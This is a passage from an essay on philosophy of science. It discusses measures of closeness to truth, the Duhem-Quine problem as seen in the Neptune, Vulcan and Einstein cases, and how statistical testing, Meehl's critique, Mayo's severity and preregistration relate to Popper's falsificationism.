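The debate continues, though some recent work no longer tries to measure how far a theory is from the whole truth. In *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, Romero (2026) gives each claim about a quantity a score between 0 and 1, based on the gap between the claimed value and the value the evidence supports. He then averages the scores, giving more weight to claims that matter more for the problem at hand. Miller's objection does not arise in the same way, because Romero fixes a list of elementary claims in advance.

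The ranking then depends on which features are listed and how they are weighted. On our hot, rainy and windy day, "cold, rainy and windy" gets two features out of three right, and "hot, dry and still" gets one. If temperature matters three times as much as either of the other features, the scores become 2/5 and 3/5, and the order reverses. Romero accepts that there is no unique way to choose the weights, or the scales for measuring gaps. Choosing them to suit a purpose is reasonable if someone wants a forecast for that purpose, but it does not establish that one theory is closer to the truth in general.

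In Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (3)* (2025), Zamora Bonilla asks how close to the truth a hypothesis *H* seems in light of evidence *E*. His measure is the probability of *H* given *E*, divided by the probability that at least one of *H* and *E* is true. It gives higher scores to bold hypotheses that fit the evidence. But if *E* contradicts *H*, the probability of *H* given *E* is zero, so in this form the measure gives every refuted theory the same score.

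Yafeng Shan's collection *Karl Popper and the Open Future of the Philosophy of Science* (2026) includes a chapter by Óscar González-Castán on how different types of scientific mistake affect Popper's notion of verisimilitude. In *Knowledge in the World*, González-Castán (2025) proposed replacing that notion with a non-Popperian one, on which theories can become more successful, empirically and in practice, while still containing various kinds of error.

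### Can a scientist tell which theory is closer?

Two false theories are easiest to compare when both predict a single quantity whose true value scientists know fairly well. Mercury's orbit rotates by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Norton recounts that in 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated this extra rotation from an early version of general relativity, which Einstein later abandoned, and got only 18 arcseconds. The 1913 theory was still wrong about Mercury, but it was closer than Newton's. Miller (2014), in *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism*, calls this kind of approximation, of a proposed value to a true one, the only well-understood case, and sees no effective way to extend it to theories in general.

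A theory can also make a good prediction while being badly wrong about the causes of what it predicts. Paul Drude's 1900 theory of metals treated electrons as an ordinary gas. It gave roughly the right value for the ratio of metals' thermal conductivity to their electrical conductivity, because two large errors, about the electrons' heat capacity and their speed, nearly cancelled out. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (2025) therefore treats the agreement between Drude's prediction and that of Arnold Sommerfeld's later quantum theory as a coincidence.

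Scientists can sometimes compare particular assumptions instead. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026) argues that scientists can have theoretical reasons to think one part of a model is more realistic than another, even though they cannot in practice represent the world fully. A gas model that gives molecules some volume, for instance, is more realistic in that respect than one that treats them as points.

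Learning something true can take someone further from the truth. If an astronomer believes that there are either 7 or 100 planets, and then correctly learns that there are more than 7, she will conclude that there are 100.

Niiniluoto's answer is to estimate closeness, as one might estimate any quantity that one cannot observe directly. For each possible state of the world, multiply the distance of the theory from that state by the probability of the state given the evidence, and add up the results:

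expected distance of A = Σ (distance of A from state *i*) × P(state *i* given the evidence).

Suppose the evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that today is hot, rainy and windy and 20 per cent likely that it is cold, dry and still. If distance from the truth is the number of features a claim gets wrong, "hot, rainy and still" has an expected distance of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and "cold, dry and windy" has one of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. The method therefore estimates that the first claim is closer to the truth, even though the evidence rules out both. But it needs a list of the possibilities, a measure of distance and probabilities that depend on the evidence. The last requirement is the worst for Popper, because someone who denies that evidence can make a theory probable cannot use the method to estimate which universal theory is closer to the truth.

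Popper suggested that a theory's degree of corroboration indicates how close to the truth it appears at the time. Miller points out that this cannot work for refuted theories, because Popper's measure gives all of them the same score, −1. He sketches an alternative that measures how much of the content of a hypothesis *h* the evidence *e* contains:

(1 − P(*h* or *e*)) / (1 − P(*h*)).

Miller hopes that a formula like this could help us judge how nearly true a refuted theory is. But if *e* contradicts *h*, then P(*h* or *e*) = P(*h*) + P(*e*), and the formula reduces to 1 − P(*e*)/(1 − P(*h*)). Two theories refuted by the same evidence therefore get the same score if they were equally probable initially, even if one was nearly right and the other was far off. Miller admits that judgments about which theory appears closer to the truth are, for now, conjectures that we have no clear way of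 refuting with evidence.

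## When a prediction fails, what has been shown false?

To call a theory refuted is to blame it for a failed prediction, but theories do not yield predictions on their own. An astronomer who wants to predict where Uranus will be next March needs Newton's laws, the planet's present position, the masses of the other planets, a complete list of those planets, and a telescope that works. If Uranus turns up in the wrong place, any of these could be at fault. Let *t* be the theory and *a* all the auxiliary assumptions taken together. The refutation then runs:

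- If *t* and *a* are both true, then *p*.
- Not *p*.
- Therefore *t* and *a* are not both true.

This is still a valid *modus tollens*, but it shows only that *t* and *a* are not both true. To conclude that *t* is false, one also needs the premise that *a* is true.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, illustrated the point with an experiment on polarised light, whose vibrations keep to one direction. Franz Neumann had made a claim about that direction. Otto Wiener worked out that if Neumann was right, two beams crossing in a certain way should produce light and dark bands. No bands appeared, so Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of its vibrations. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's claim fit the result if brightness depended on potential energy instead.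 Duhem concluded that a physicist can be only as confident in rejecting one hypothesis as in accepting all the others used in the prediction.

For the same reason, Duhem denied that a crucial experiment could decide between two hypotheses. Newton's theory that light consists of fast particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Many took this as proof that light is a wave. Duhem replied that Foucault had refuted only the combination of the particle hypothesis and Newton's assumptions about how water acts on the particles, and that physicists could probably have built a different particle theory to fit the result if they had cared to. Even refuting the particle hypothesis itself would not have proved that light is a wave in a medium, since light might be something else. Physicists did reintroduce particles of light in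 the twentieth century, but these differed from the particles Newton had proposed.

Duhem confined his argument mainly to physics. The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine (1951) extended it to all our beliefs, including logic, in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. He held that we can test our statements about the world against experience "only as a corporate body", and that we can keep any one of them if we change enough of the rest. Someone determined to believe that there are brick houses on Elm Street could walk down the street, see none, and claim to be hallucinating. Quine did not recommend this, and thought people normally prefer the change that disturbs their other beliefs least.

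The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that Quine had shown only that people *can* hold on to any statement, not that it would be reasonable to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* answers on Quine's behalf that our standards of reasonableness are themselves beliefs that we could revise. That matters for a general theory of knowledge, but an astronomer puzzled by Uranus's orbit would not respond by revising logic. Laudan's objection seems enough to rule out blaming a failed prediction on hallucination, but it doesn't solve Duhem's problem, because scientists could often reasonably blame any of several assumptions.

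### Uranus and Mercury

In 1821 Alexis Bouvard published tables of the future positions of Uranus, and the planet soon strayed from them. One explanation listed in *Game of Orbits* (2018) is that Newton's law of gravitation did not hold exactly so far from the sun. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England instead gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and each calculated where an eighth would have to be. Le Verrier could not interest French astronomers in looking for it, so he wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. The letter arrived on 23 September 1846. That night Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, compared the stars they could see with a map and found the planet now called Neptune. According to the philosopher Donald Gillies, it was 52 arcminutes, or just under one degree, from the predicted place.

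Le Verrier then turned to the rotation of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers track by its perihelion, the point closest to the sun. *The Transits of Extrasolar Planets with Moons* (2011) gives the measured rotation as 5600 arcseconds per century and the Newtonian prediction as 5557, a gap of 43. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that another planet, or at least a belt of smaller bodies, orbited the sun inside Mercury's orbit. The proposed planet became known as Vulcan, and an amateur soon reported seeing it cross the sun. According to *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017), Le Verrier admitted that this object was too light to explain Mercury's motion but still believed in Vulcan. It did not reappear when predicted. Observers reported it again during an eclipse in 1878, and *Karl Popper, meet the Hydra* mentions searches as late as 1908. In 1915 Einstein's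 general theory of relativity explained the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

Le Verrier responded to both anomalies by proposing an unseen planet, Neptune for Uranus and Vulcan for Mercury. The false assumption was the list of planets in the first case and Newton's law in the second. Nobody could have told this from the anomalies alone. Duhem thought that physicists' "good sense" would eventually settle such questions. But it was sensible to look for Vulcan after Neptune had been found, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the two cases make good sense look like a poor guide.

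Further observations separated the cases but did not logically settle whether Newton's law was false. The failure to find Vulcan refuted only the combination of Newton's law and the hypothesis that a planet of the right size was in the right place. A belt of small bodies could still have explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers tolerated the anomaly for more than fifty years and gave up Newton's theory only when they had a better one.

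### How Einstein treated bad news

Popper regarded Einstein as a model of scientific conduct. He told an interviewer that Einstein's example shows that science consists of bold guesses subject to "merciless criticism", though Einstein himself did not consistently fit this description.

In *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, Janssen and Renn (2021) use the surviving manuscript to reconstruct how Einstein and Besso tested Einstein's draft theory on Mercury in 1913. Einstein first got a perihelion motion of 1821 arcseconds per century, more than three times the effect of all the other planets together, and wrote "independently checked" beside it. But his value for the sun's mass was ten times too large, and because the formula squares the mass, his result was a hundred times too large. The error was in an auxiliary assumption, and Besso seems to have found it.

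The corrected figure, 18 arcseconds, was still 25 short. The two men looked for other effects that might explain the difference, such as the sun's rotation, but that effect was far too small and in the wrong direction. Einstein kept quiet about the result and worked on the theory for two more years. Janssen and Renn say that on Popper's principles he should have accepted that the theory was false and started again, but they call his decision "perfectly rational". They argue that a prediction of 1800 arcseconds would have ruled out the theory, whereas 18 was merely disappointing.

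A follower of Popper could fairly reply that Einstein would have gained nothing here by going back to Newton's theory, which accounted for none of the 43 arcseconds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Popper did not require scientists to drop a theory after one failed prediction, especially when no rival did better. But this reply makes refutation less decisive than it sounded. The draft theory's prediction of 18 arcseconds counted as evidence against it, to be weighed along with other evidence, and Einstein listed it among his reasons when he explained in November 1915 why he had abandoned the theory. By then he had equations that gave 43, and Norton observes that from then on a gap of 25 arcseconds would have been reason enough to doubt any new theory of gravitation.

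Einstein was also slow to accept other people's experimental results when they contradicted his theory. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the earth was moving through the ether, the medium that physicists then believed carried light, and found none, as special relativity requires. In 1925 Dayton Miller, the president of the American Physical Society, announced that he had repeated the experiment on Mount Wilson in California and detected such motion. Popper liked to recall that Einstein at once declared that he would give up his theory if the result held up. Einstein did write in a newspaper article that relativity could not survive if Miller was right, but, as Norton shows, he immediately added that there was practically no probability of that and told readers he would happily bet against it.

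Most physicists agreed with him. Two journalists, William Broad and Nicholas Wade, complained in 1983 that Miller's audience should have abandoned relativity on the spot or at least treated it as provisional. The philosopher Robert Crease replies in *Finding the flaw in falsifiability* that it would have been irrational to do so because of one contrary experiment when so many others agreed with Michelson and Morley. That seems right, but nobody in 1925 could say exactly what was wrong with Miller's measurements. Einstein suspected temperature differences. Miller had worried about temperature himself, but came to believe that his own tests had ruled it out. Robert Shankland and colleagues also blamed temperature when they reanalysed the data in 1955, but they admitted that they could not establish a "direct and general quantitative correlation" with conditions in the hut. *The classical ether-drift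 experiments* (2013), which quotes this admission, takes the minority view that Miller had found something real. Roberts (2006), in *An Explanation of Dayton Miller's Anomalous "Ether Drift" Result*, traces the apparent signal to a large drift in the instrument and to Miller's way of averaging his readings. If he is right, physicists dismissed the refutation some eighty years before anyone could fully explain the error.

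Einstein could not reliably spot faulty experiments, though. *Introduction to Volume 15 of The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein* (Buchwald, Illy and colleagues, 2018) reports that in the same years he became convinced by Emil Rupp's experiments, which seemed to show that atoms emit light over a period of time rather than in an instant. Nobody managed to reproduce them.

### Deciding to accept an observation

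Miller's case raises a difficulty that would remain even if every auxiliary assumption were beyond doubt. Scientists must accept the premise "not *p*" before they can refute a theory. Hans Reichenbach argued in 1935, in response to Popper's book, that refutation is never purely deductive, because scientists know the results of their observations only with some probability, however high. If a report of a black swan is 95 per cent likely to be true, we can conclude only that "all swans are white" is at least 95 per cent likely to be false. Reichenbach regarded reasoning with probabilities as inductive, so he thought Popper's method still relied on induction.

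Popper agreed that observation reports are fallible, but he did not assign them probabilities. Anyone who doubts a basic statement, such as "there is a black swan on this lake", can test it by deducing other statements from it and checking them. The checks rest on further statements, which one could also test, and Popper wrote that the procedure "has no natural end". Scientists have to stop at statements they agree to accept for the time being. He held that experience may lead them to accept a basic statement but cannot justify the statement. They can deduce that a theory is false only after they have accepted a basic statement that contradicts it.

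This keeps the logic free of induction. But if scientists have no reason to think the report true, they have no reason to think the theory false either, and have only agreed to treat it as false. If they do have a reason, for instance that three observers saw the bird on a clear day, they have the kind of positive reason for believing a statement that Popper said nobody can have. He could have allowed such reasons for reports about one bird on one lake while still denying them for laws. That would have been a more natural position, and it would have given Reichenbach part of what he wanted.

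Scientists may also disagree about what was observed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Eddington's eclipse photographs could test Einstein's theory against Newton's because supporters of both were prepared to accept the measurements. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued that people's theories affect what they observe. If supporters of rival theories regularly rejected each other's reports, they could not use observations to decide between the theories.

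### Which rescues are legitimate?

Popper knew that logic always allows someone to save a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption, so he proposed a methodological rule that scientists may introduce a new assumption to save a theory only if it leads to new predictions that could themselves fail. The hypothesis that Neptune existed met this condition, because astronomers could use it to work out where to point a telescope. An assumption that leads to no new test is ad hoc. Popper objected on these grounds to Marxists who attributed capitalism's survival to counter-revolutionaries without specifying what these people had done or what to expect next.

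Norton objects that whether a hypothesis is ad hoc depends on irrelevant history. Popper would reject a hypothesis that a scientist devised to fit facts she already knew, but accept the same hypothesis if she had thought of it before learning those facts. An inductivist would ask only how well the evidence supports the hypothesis, regardless of who thought of it or when. This is a good objection to one meaning of "ad hoc", under which even the Neptune hypothesis would be ad hoc, since Le Verrier calculated the planet's position to fit the known motion of Uranus. But the objection does not apply to the rule about new predictions, because what follows from a hypothesis does not depend on why anyone proposed it.

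A more serious weakness is that the rule permits too much. It allows Vulcan, which was as testable as Neptune. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who worked alongside Popper in London, imagined in 1970 a planet that strays from its Newtonian path. Physicists suggest that an unseen planet is pulling it. When they cannot find the unseen planet, they suggest that a cloud of dust is hiding it, and so on. Each suggestion is testable, and each fails, but nobody gives up Newton's theory, because there is nothing to replace it with.

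Lakatos therefore judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme, rather than single theories. A programme has a core that its supporters refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws, and a surrounding belt of assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. It is progressive if the adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and at least some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain facts that other people have already discovered, or if the new predictions keep failing. By this test, the Newtonian programme was progressing in 1846, when astronomers found Neptune, but its treatment of Mercury was degenerating by 1900.

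Lakatos's account describes the two cases better than Popper's rule does, but mostly with hindsight. He set no limit on how long a programme may go without success before its supporters should abandon it, and any limit would be hard to defend. The idea of an eighth planet existed by 1834, twelve years before Neptune was found, so a ten-year limit would have ended the search too early. Without any limit, however, physicists could still be looking for Vulcan.

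### How firm is a refutation?

The Duhem problem does not make refutation and verification equally hopeless. If *t* and *a* together imply *p*, then *t* cannot be true when *a* is true and *p* is false. So anyone who is willing to assign probabilities must accept that

P(*t*) ≤ 1 − P(*a* and not *p*).

Suppose that, after the experiment, a physicist is 90 per cent sure of the auxiliary assumptions and 95 per cent sure that the prediction failed. If the theory is true, she must be wrong about at least one of these, and the chance of that is at most 10 + 5 = 15 per cent. She can therefore give the theory a probability of at most 15 per cent. A successful prediction sets no minimum probability for the theory, because false theories can make successful predictions too.

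The catch is in the words "after the experiment". Someone who was very sure of the theory beforehand will respond to the failure by becoming less sure of the auxiliary assumptions, as Le Verrier did with the list of planets, or less sure of the observation, as Einstein did with Miller's. The inequality then does little harm to the theory. To make a refutation stick, scientists have to test the other suspects separately. *Karl Popper, meet the Hydra* describes how much of this work went into LIGO, a pair of American observatories built to detect gravitational waves. One summer, false signals turned out to come from ravens that were cooling their beaks on frosty pipes. The observatories are 3,000 kilometres apart, so a local disturbance at one is unlikely to show up at the other at the right moment. (Where a theory predicts only probabilities, chance is a further suspect.)

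Some of the auxiliary assumptions are themselves universal laws. Duhem pointed out that astronomers who test Newton's theory rely on the laws of optics whenever they use a telescope. Even if no one can ever have reason to think a universal law true, an astronomer can have reason to think Newton's theory false, because her test only needs the laws of optics to hold well enough in her telescope while she is observing. She can check this by pointing the telescope at stars whose positions she already knows, though she still has to trust that it will also work on Mercury. Her claim to have shown Newton's theory false is only as firm as her reasons for trusting the telescope. It is still firmer than any claim to have shown the theory true, because it depends on one instrument and a few nights' observations rather than on every planet at every time.

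## How can a statistical test refute a hypothesis?

Many scientific hypotheses give only the probability of an outcome, so no outcome strictly contradicts them. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, though the probability is only about 1 in 10³⁰. In 1934 Popper admitted that this problem must look like "a fatal blow to my basic ideas on method". Physicists use hypotheses about probability all the time, yet by his criterion these had no empirical content.

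Tossing a coin more often does not make it possible to refute the hypothesis that it is fair. If long runs of heads keep turning up, a defender of the hypothesis can treat them all as parts of one longer, improbable sequence, which a fair coin will also produce eventually.

### Popper's rule for improbable outcomes

Popper answered that scientists have to decide to treat very improbable outcomes as ruled out. After a hundred heads, they can call the hypothesis that the coin is fair "practically falsified", meaning useless for prediction. This is a rule of method rather than logic, like his rule against ad hoc rescues.

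Popper proposed that scientists should never explain reproducible effects "as accumulations of accidents". Without this rule, someone could claim that particles move at random, and that the law of gravity seems to hold only because we live in a period when they all happen to move as the law requires. The chance of this in any one period is minute, but in a long enough history such a period is almost certain to occur. The same argument could explain away any regularity.

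The rule sets no threshold for when an outcome is too improbable. Popper later added that this is a matter of degree, and one of the main problems of mathematical statistics. The test also depends on how the tester describes the outcome. If a coin is fair, any particular sequence of a hundred tosses is as improbable as a hundred heads, so a tester who applied the rule to exact sequences would always reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair. The tester has to pick a feature, such as the number of heads, and calculate how probable so extreme a number would be with a fair coin. Statisticians were working out how to do this in the 1920s and 1930s. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, find it odd that Popper ignored them.

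### Fisher, Neyman and Pearson

Suppose a machine is meant to put an average of 150 grams of tea in each packet. The weights have a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of 10 grams. An inspector weighs 100 packets and gets an average of 152 grams.

The null hypothesis here is that the machine's true average is 150. If that is so, the averages of different samples of 100 packets will still vary, with a standard deviation of 10/√100 = 1 gram. Statisticians call this the standard error. The inspector's result is two standard errors too high, and the chance of an average at least that high is about 0.023. This is the p-value: the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. (If the inspector would have worried just as much about an average of 148, the p-value is twice as large.)

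The British statistician Ronald Fisher treated a small p-value as evidence against the null hypothesis. Researchers commonly reject the null if the p-value is below 0.05 or, more strictly, below 0.01, so the inspector would reject it at 0.05 but not at 0.01. Fisher's test does not require a rival hypothesis. He also held that an experiment may disprove the null hypothesis but never proves it, which is much like Popper's view.

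Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson treated a test as a rule for choosing between hypotheses, and asked how often the rule would lead to errors. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and keeping a false one is a Type II error. The power of a test is the probability of rejecting the null when a particular alternative is true. If the inspector rejects whenever the sample average exceeds 151.64 grams, the Type I error rate is 5 per cent. The power is 64 per cent if the true average is 152, and 91 per cent if it is 153. Weighing 400 packets instead of 100 would raise the power against 152 to 99 per cent, with the Type I error rate still at 5 per cent.

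Neyman and Pearson thus supplied numbers for Popper's rule, though someone still has to choose the acceptable error rates. Even with these numbers, the rule is not a form of *modus tollens*. "If the null hypothesis is true, this result is improbable; the result occurred; therefore the null hypothesis is improbable" is not a valid argument. If a lottery is honest, a person who buys one ticket will very probably lose, but her winning would not show that the lottery was probably rigged. Similarly, a p-value of 0.023 does not mean that there is a 2.3 per cent chance that the machine is correctly set. That chance also depends on how plausible the null hypothesis was beforehand and on how well the alternatives explain the result.

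Popper's insistence on reproducible effects helps here. Someone winning the lottery once is no reason to suspect it, but the same person winning every week would be. Similarly, an inspector who finds an average near 152 on ten different days has a far stronger case than one who finds it once.

### Meehl's paradox

Even if the inspector is right to reject the null hypothesis, he still does not know why the packets are overweight. He may suspect a worn valve, but damp tea would have the same effect, and faulty scales would produce the same readings. In psychology, the gap between the statistical result and the explanation is usually much wider. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, complained that his fellow psychologists tended to overlook it. A psychologist deduces from a theory about unconscious processes that one group will score higher than another, rejects the hypothesis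 that it does not, and takes this as support for the theory. But many other theories imply the same difference. Meehl thought no competent psychologist would say outright that a p-value of 0.001 makes a theory 99.9 per cent certain, but he thought many felt something of the sort.

Meehl's main argument starts from the claim that "no difference" is almost always false when the subjects are people. For example, children whose fathers have different religions are almost bound to differ slightly in how fast they can name colours, because religion is related to social class, and class to schooling and vocabulary. Meehl and his colleague David Lykken had data on 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, religious preference, dancing and interest in woodworking, for more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors. They found a statistically significant relationship in 91 per cent of the pairs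 of variables.

A large enough study will reject "no difference" almost every time, so a theory that predicts a difference only has to get the direction right to pass. A theory with no merit will do that half the time. Meehl compared such a success to a meteorological theory correctly predicting rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

The table shows how this depends on the size of the study, both for a worthless theory that guesses the direction of a difference and for a theory that is right about it. In this example, two groups really differ by 1.5 IQ points, with a standard deviation of 15, and researchers test for a difference in the predicted direction at the 5 per cent level.

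| People in each group | Worthless theory passes | Correct theory passes | Second chance divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 13% | 1.8 |
| 500 | 24% | 47% | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 50% | Over 99% | 2.0 |

In physics, better data make a test harder for a theory to pass, because physical theories usually predict a number. Einstein's final theory gave 43 arcseconds per century for the unexplained part of Mercury's motion. Suppose that, without the theory, any value from 0 to 100 had seemed equally likely. If astronomers could measure the motion only to within 10 arcseconds either way, the theory would have had a 20 per cent chance of agreeing with them by luck, compared with 2 per cent if they could measure it to within 1 arcsecond. Einstein's 1913 draft gave only 18 arcseconds, but it would have passed the kind of test that Meehl found in psychology, because it got the direction right.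 Meehl (1990) later wrote that a significance test endangers a strong theory, which predicts a number, when the result is significant, but that the same result counts as a success for a weak theory, which predicts only a direction.

In a blog post, *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), Gelman agrees that a psychologist who rejects a straw-man null hypothesis is not doing what Popper recommended. One of his readers objected that psychologists often use zero as a boundary, not as a straw man. If a theory predicts a positive effect and the effect is really negative, more data make the error easier to detect. The reader is right, and the test is therefore worth doing whenever a negative effect is a serious possibility.

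Meehl also claimed that success in a larger study corroborates the theory less. That depends on how one measures corroboration. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, sets out a formula that Popper proposed for the severity of a test. Where *e* is the evidence, *h* the hypothesis and *b* the background knowledge, it is

severity = P(*e* given *h* and *b*) / P(*e* given *b*).

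The last column of the table shows this value when background knowledge gives no hint of the direction. It rises slightly with the size of the study, because a correct theory also passes more often. But it can never exceed 2, whereas in the Mercury example it would be about 5 with the poor measurements and about 50 with the good ones. Popper also asked for evidence whose probability on background knowledge alone is well below one half, and by that standard the large study is the easier test. By either standard, Meehl was right that more data cannot make up for a vague prediction.

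He conceded that his argument is less convincing for experiments in which researchers assign people to groups at random, since a treatment may have almost no effect on anything. He also described how psychologists made matters worse by blaming an auxiliary assumption when a prediction failed, then testing that assumption in a new study that relied on further doubtful ones. An energetic researcher could do this for a whole career "without ever once refuting or corroborating so much as a single strand" of the theory.

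Meehl had no remedy, because he did not think psychologists could produce theories that predict exact numbers at will. Gelman does not urge them to try either. But a researcher whose theory predicts only the direction of a difference can still ask how large a difference the data support.

### Mayo's severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built an account of statistical testing around that question. Like Popper, she calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably have failed it. Robert (2011), in *Error and Inference*, explains that by failing she means that the test would have produced data that agree with the hypothesis less well than the actual data do.

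Take the inspector's 100 packets again, and the claim that the machine's true average is above 151 grams. If the claim is false, the true average is 151 or less. The hardest case to detect is exactly 151. In that case the inspector would have got a sample average below 152 with a probability of 0.84, since 152 is one standard error above 151. So the claim passes with a severity of 0.84. In general, for the claim that the average is above *m*,

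severity = P(sample average below 152, if the true average is *m*).

| Claim about the true average | Severity |
|---|---|
| Above 150 grams | 0.98 |
| Above 151 grams | 0.84 |
| Above 152 grams | 0.50 |
| Above 153 grams | 0.16 |

The inspector has good evidence that the machine overfills the packets and fair evidence that the excess is more than 1 gram. He has no good evidence that it is more than 2 grams, even though 152 is his best single estimate. If he had weighed 10,000 packets and got an average of 150.2, the standard error would be 0.1 gram and the p-value would again be 0.023, but the severity of "above 151" would be practically zero. Severity therefore deals with part of Meehl's complaint, because it stops a researcher with a huge sample from presenting a tiny difference as a large one. It doesn't show that the researcher's theory explains the difference.

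Dale (2022), in *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing*, quotes two principles that Mayo draws from this idea. According to the weak principle, data are not good evidence for a claim if the test had very little chance of exposing the claim as false. Popper could have agreed with that. According to the full principle, data are good evidence for a claim to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test. Mayo and Popper disagree here. Brian Haig points out in Gelman, Haig and colleagues (2019), *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"*, that Popper accepted only deductive inference, while Mayo thinks science also needs induction. An inspector who concludes that the machine averages more than 151 grams is making a claim about packets nobody has weighed. For Popper, surviving the test would only be a fact about the past. Mayo does not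 treat 0.84 as the probability that the claim is true, but she thinks high severity warrants the inference.

Robert objects that nobody can calculate severity without knowing how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were false. That is easy for the tea, because the only alternatives are other averages. But if general relativity is false, the truth may be a theory no one has thought of, so no one can say how probable 43 arcseconds would be under it. Mayo makes a similar complaint about methods that assign probabilities to theories, and Robert replies that it applies equally to her own method. Her answer is to test large theories piecemeal, through many small claims about particular experimental effects, until scientists know enough to test the theory as a whole. That seems sensible, but it means that severity is a number for claims about quantities and a more informal judgment for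 theories.

### Checking models known to be false

Gelman and Shalizi have found a use for refutation in Bayesian statistics. Bayesian statisticians start with a prior probability for each possible value of an unknown quantity and use the data to revise it. Many people think scientists learn in the same way, with theories becoming more or less probable as evidence comes in. Gelman and Shalizi think this misdescribes the best work in their own field, social science, where researchers know that all their models are false. Revising probabilities also cannot reveal that every model being considered is bad. If a statistician considers three models, their probabilities add up to 1 whatever the data are, so the least bad one may end up looking almost certain.

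They therefore recommend a further step. After fitting a model, the statistician uses it to simulate many sets of data of the same size as the real one, and checks whether the real data look like the simulated ones. For a feature *T* of the data, chosen so that large values indicate a poor fit, one can calculate

p = P(*T* in simulated data > *T* in the real data, given the fitted model).

A very small p-value means that the model would hardly ever produce data like the real data on the measure being tested. Like Fisher's test, this check doesn't require a rival model. Gelman and Shalizi generally prefer to compare graphs, because a graph can also show how the model fails.

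Gelman and the political scientist Gary King found such a failure when they studied the redrawing of electoral districts for American state legislatures. They began with a standard model in which redistricting shifts the advantage towards one party by a constant amount. Under this model, plotting each state's bias after an election year against its bias before gives two parallel lines, one for states that had redrawn their districts and one for states that had not. The actual lines were far from parallel, because bias persisted much more strongly in the states that had not redrawn their districts. A new model led them to conclude instead that redistricting mainly reduced bias, whichever party the bias had favoured.

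Similarly, in another of Gelman's projects, on income and voting, the researchers began with a model in which some states could be more Republican than others but income had the same effect on votes in every state. Graphs showed that this model did not fit the data. When the researchers let the effect of income vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

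These are refutations, but they serve a different purpose from Popper's. Gelman and Shalizi already know that the model is false, and that with enough data they could reject any model they have ever used. They test the model to find where it is wrong enough to mislead them, and then they usually expand it rather than discard it. Unlike a simple rule of discarding refuted theories, this approach makes sense of keeping false but useful models.

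It is less clear that they have avoided positive support. They call the case against induction "pretty much right", but they also write that when severe tests fail to find an error in part of a model, the inferences people draw from that part "become more credible", which Popper could not have said. They explain this by saying that such inferences follow deductively from the model's assumptions, for example that a sample is random. This is true, but someone who relies on the inferences still needs a reason to accept the assumptions.

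### Does it help to publish the plan first?

The error rates above are correct only if researchers do not pick which results to report. Suppose a researcher tests three true null hypotheses independently, each at the 5 per cent level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. With twenty tests it is 64 per cent. If the researcher then reports only the significant result, a practice known as p-hacking, readers will think the error rate was 5 per cent.

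One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan of their hypotheses, methods and analyses before they begin a study, so that others can compare the plan with what they report. The psychologist Daniel Lakens and his colleagues defend the practice by arguing that it lets others judge how severe a test was, and they appeal to both Popper and Mayo. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), Mayo agrees with Lakens that preregistration needs a justification from the philosophy of science. She is glad that some social sciences are adopting it from medical trials.

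Rubin argues that preregistration does not help anyone judge severity in Popper's sense. Popper's formula refers only to the evidence, the hypothesis and the background knowledge, not to how the researcher chose them. If someone reports one test of one hypothesis at the 5 per cent level, the error rate for that hypothesis is 5 per cent, however many other hypotheses she has secretly tested. Popper did say that evidence corroborates a theory only if it comes from sincere attempts to refute the theory, but Rubin argues that this is not a ban on p-hacking, because Popper did not mean sincerity as a state of mind. On Rubin's reading, Popper meant that the predicted result should be improbable on background knowledge and that an accepted rival theory should predict something else. Other scientists can check both conditions without seeing a preregistered plan, and Popper relied on their criticism,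 not on anyone's honesty, to correct for bias. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) similarly argues that p-hacking inflates error rates on Mayo's approach but not on what the paper calls the formal inference approach.

Rubin is right about the single hypothesis. But a reader usually wants to know how surprising it is that the researcher had a significant result to report, and that depends on how many tests she ran. If background knowledge includes that she ran twenty tests and reported the best, she was likely to have a significant result to report, and Popper's own formula gives a low severity. Critics can take this into account only if they know about the other nineteen tests, so Popper's reliance on public criticism seems to support preregistration rather than count against it.

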